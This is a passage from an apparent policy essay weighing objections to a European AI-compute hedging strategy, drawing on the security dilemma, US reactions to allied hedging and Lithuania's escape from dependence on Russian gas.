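Brookings expects Washington to object even to a modest coalition, perhaps by adding conditions to chip licences or using its security guarantees as leverage. Brookings advises the coalition's members not to use lithography and other essential supplies as leverage, because this would invite confrontation. That is good advice for ordinary disputes, but not for a complete cutoff.

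### The objections to doing both

A European reserve is too small to change American or Chinese plans much, since both countries are already building far more than Europe, mainly because of each other. Some critics argue that hedging feeds an AI race, because a European programme might lead China to build more or convince Americans that their allies are becoming competitors. Jervis's account of 1914 supports this argument, since governments that feared falling behind helped to bring about the war they feared. The objection is stronger against a successful frontier project, and strongest against secret offensive programmes.

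Simón and Figiaconi point out that there is little research on how great powers respond to hedging. Recent American behaviour suggests that their response depends on the form it takes. According to CFR's *Will U.S. Allies Succeed in Hedging Against the United States?* (2026), President Trump has applauded his allies' plans to spend more on defence, though he expects them to buy American weapons. He also welcomed Canada's first approach to China, but later threatened new tariffs if the two countries signed a trade deal. Europe would therefore take a greater risk by moving closer to Beijing than by building its own backups.

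Canada and Britain also got little from Beijing, mainly lower Chinese duties on canola oil and whisky. Leaving American suppliers is not easy either. Portugal ruled out buying F-35 fighters in the spring of 2025 because it doubted American reliability, but went ahead with the purchase by the end of the year.

Other critics worry that cooperation makes states complacent. Jervis warns that a government too conscious of the security dilemma may treat an aggressor as merely frightened, as British leaders did with Hitler in the 1930s. Even real defences can serve aggression. In 1936, Germany's foreign minister said he expected Central European countries to change their foreign policies once German fortifications made it impossible for France to help them.

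Europe's dependence on Russian gas is a more recent warning. Russia supplied about 45 per cent of the EU's gas imports in 2021, and many governments had assumed that trade made a cutoff unlikely. Lithuania was better prepared because it had opened a terminal for liquefied gas in 2014 while still buying from Russia. The prospect of an alternative probably helped it get a lower price from Gazprom that year. Consumers paid for the terminal through a surcharge on gas, but in April 2022 Lithuania became the first EU country to stop importing Russian gas.
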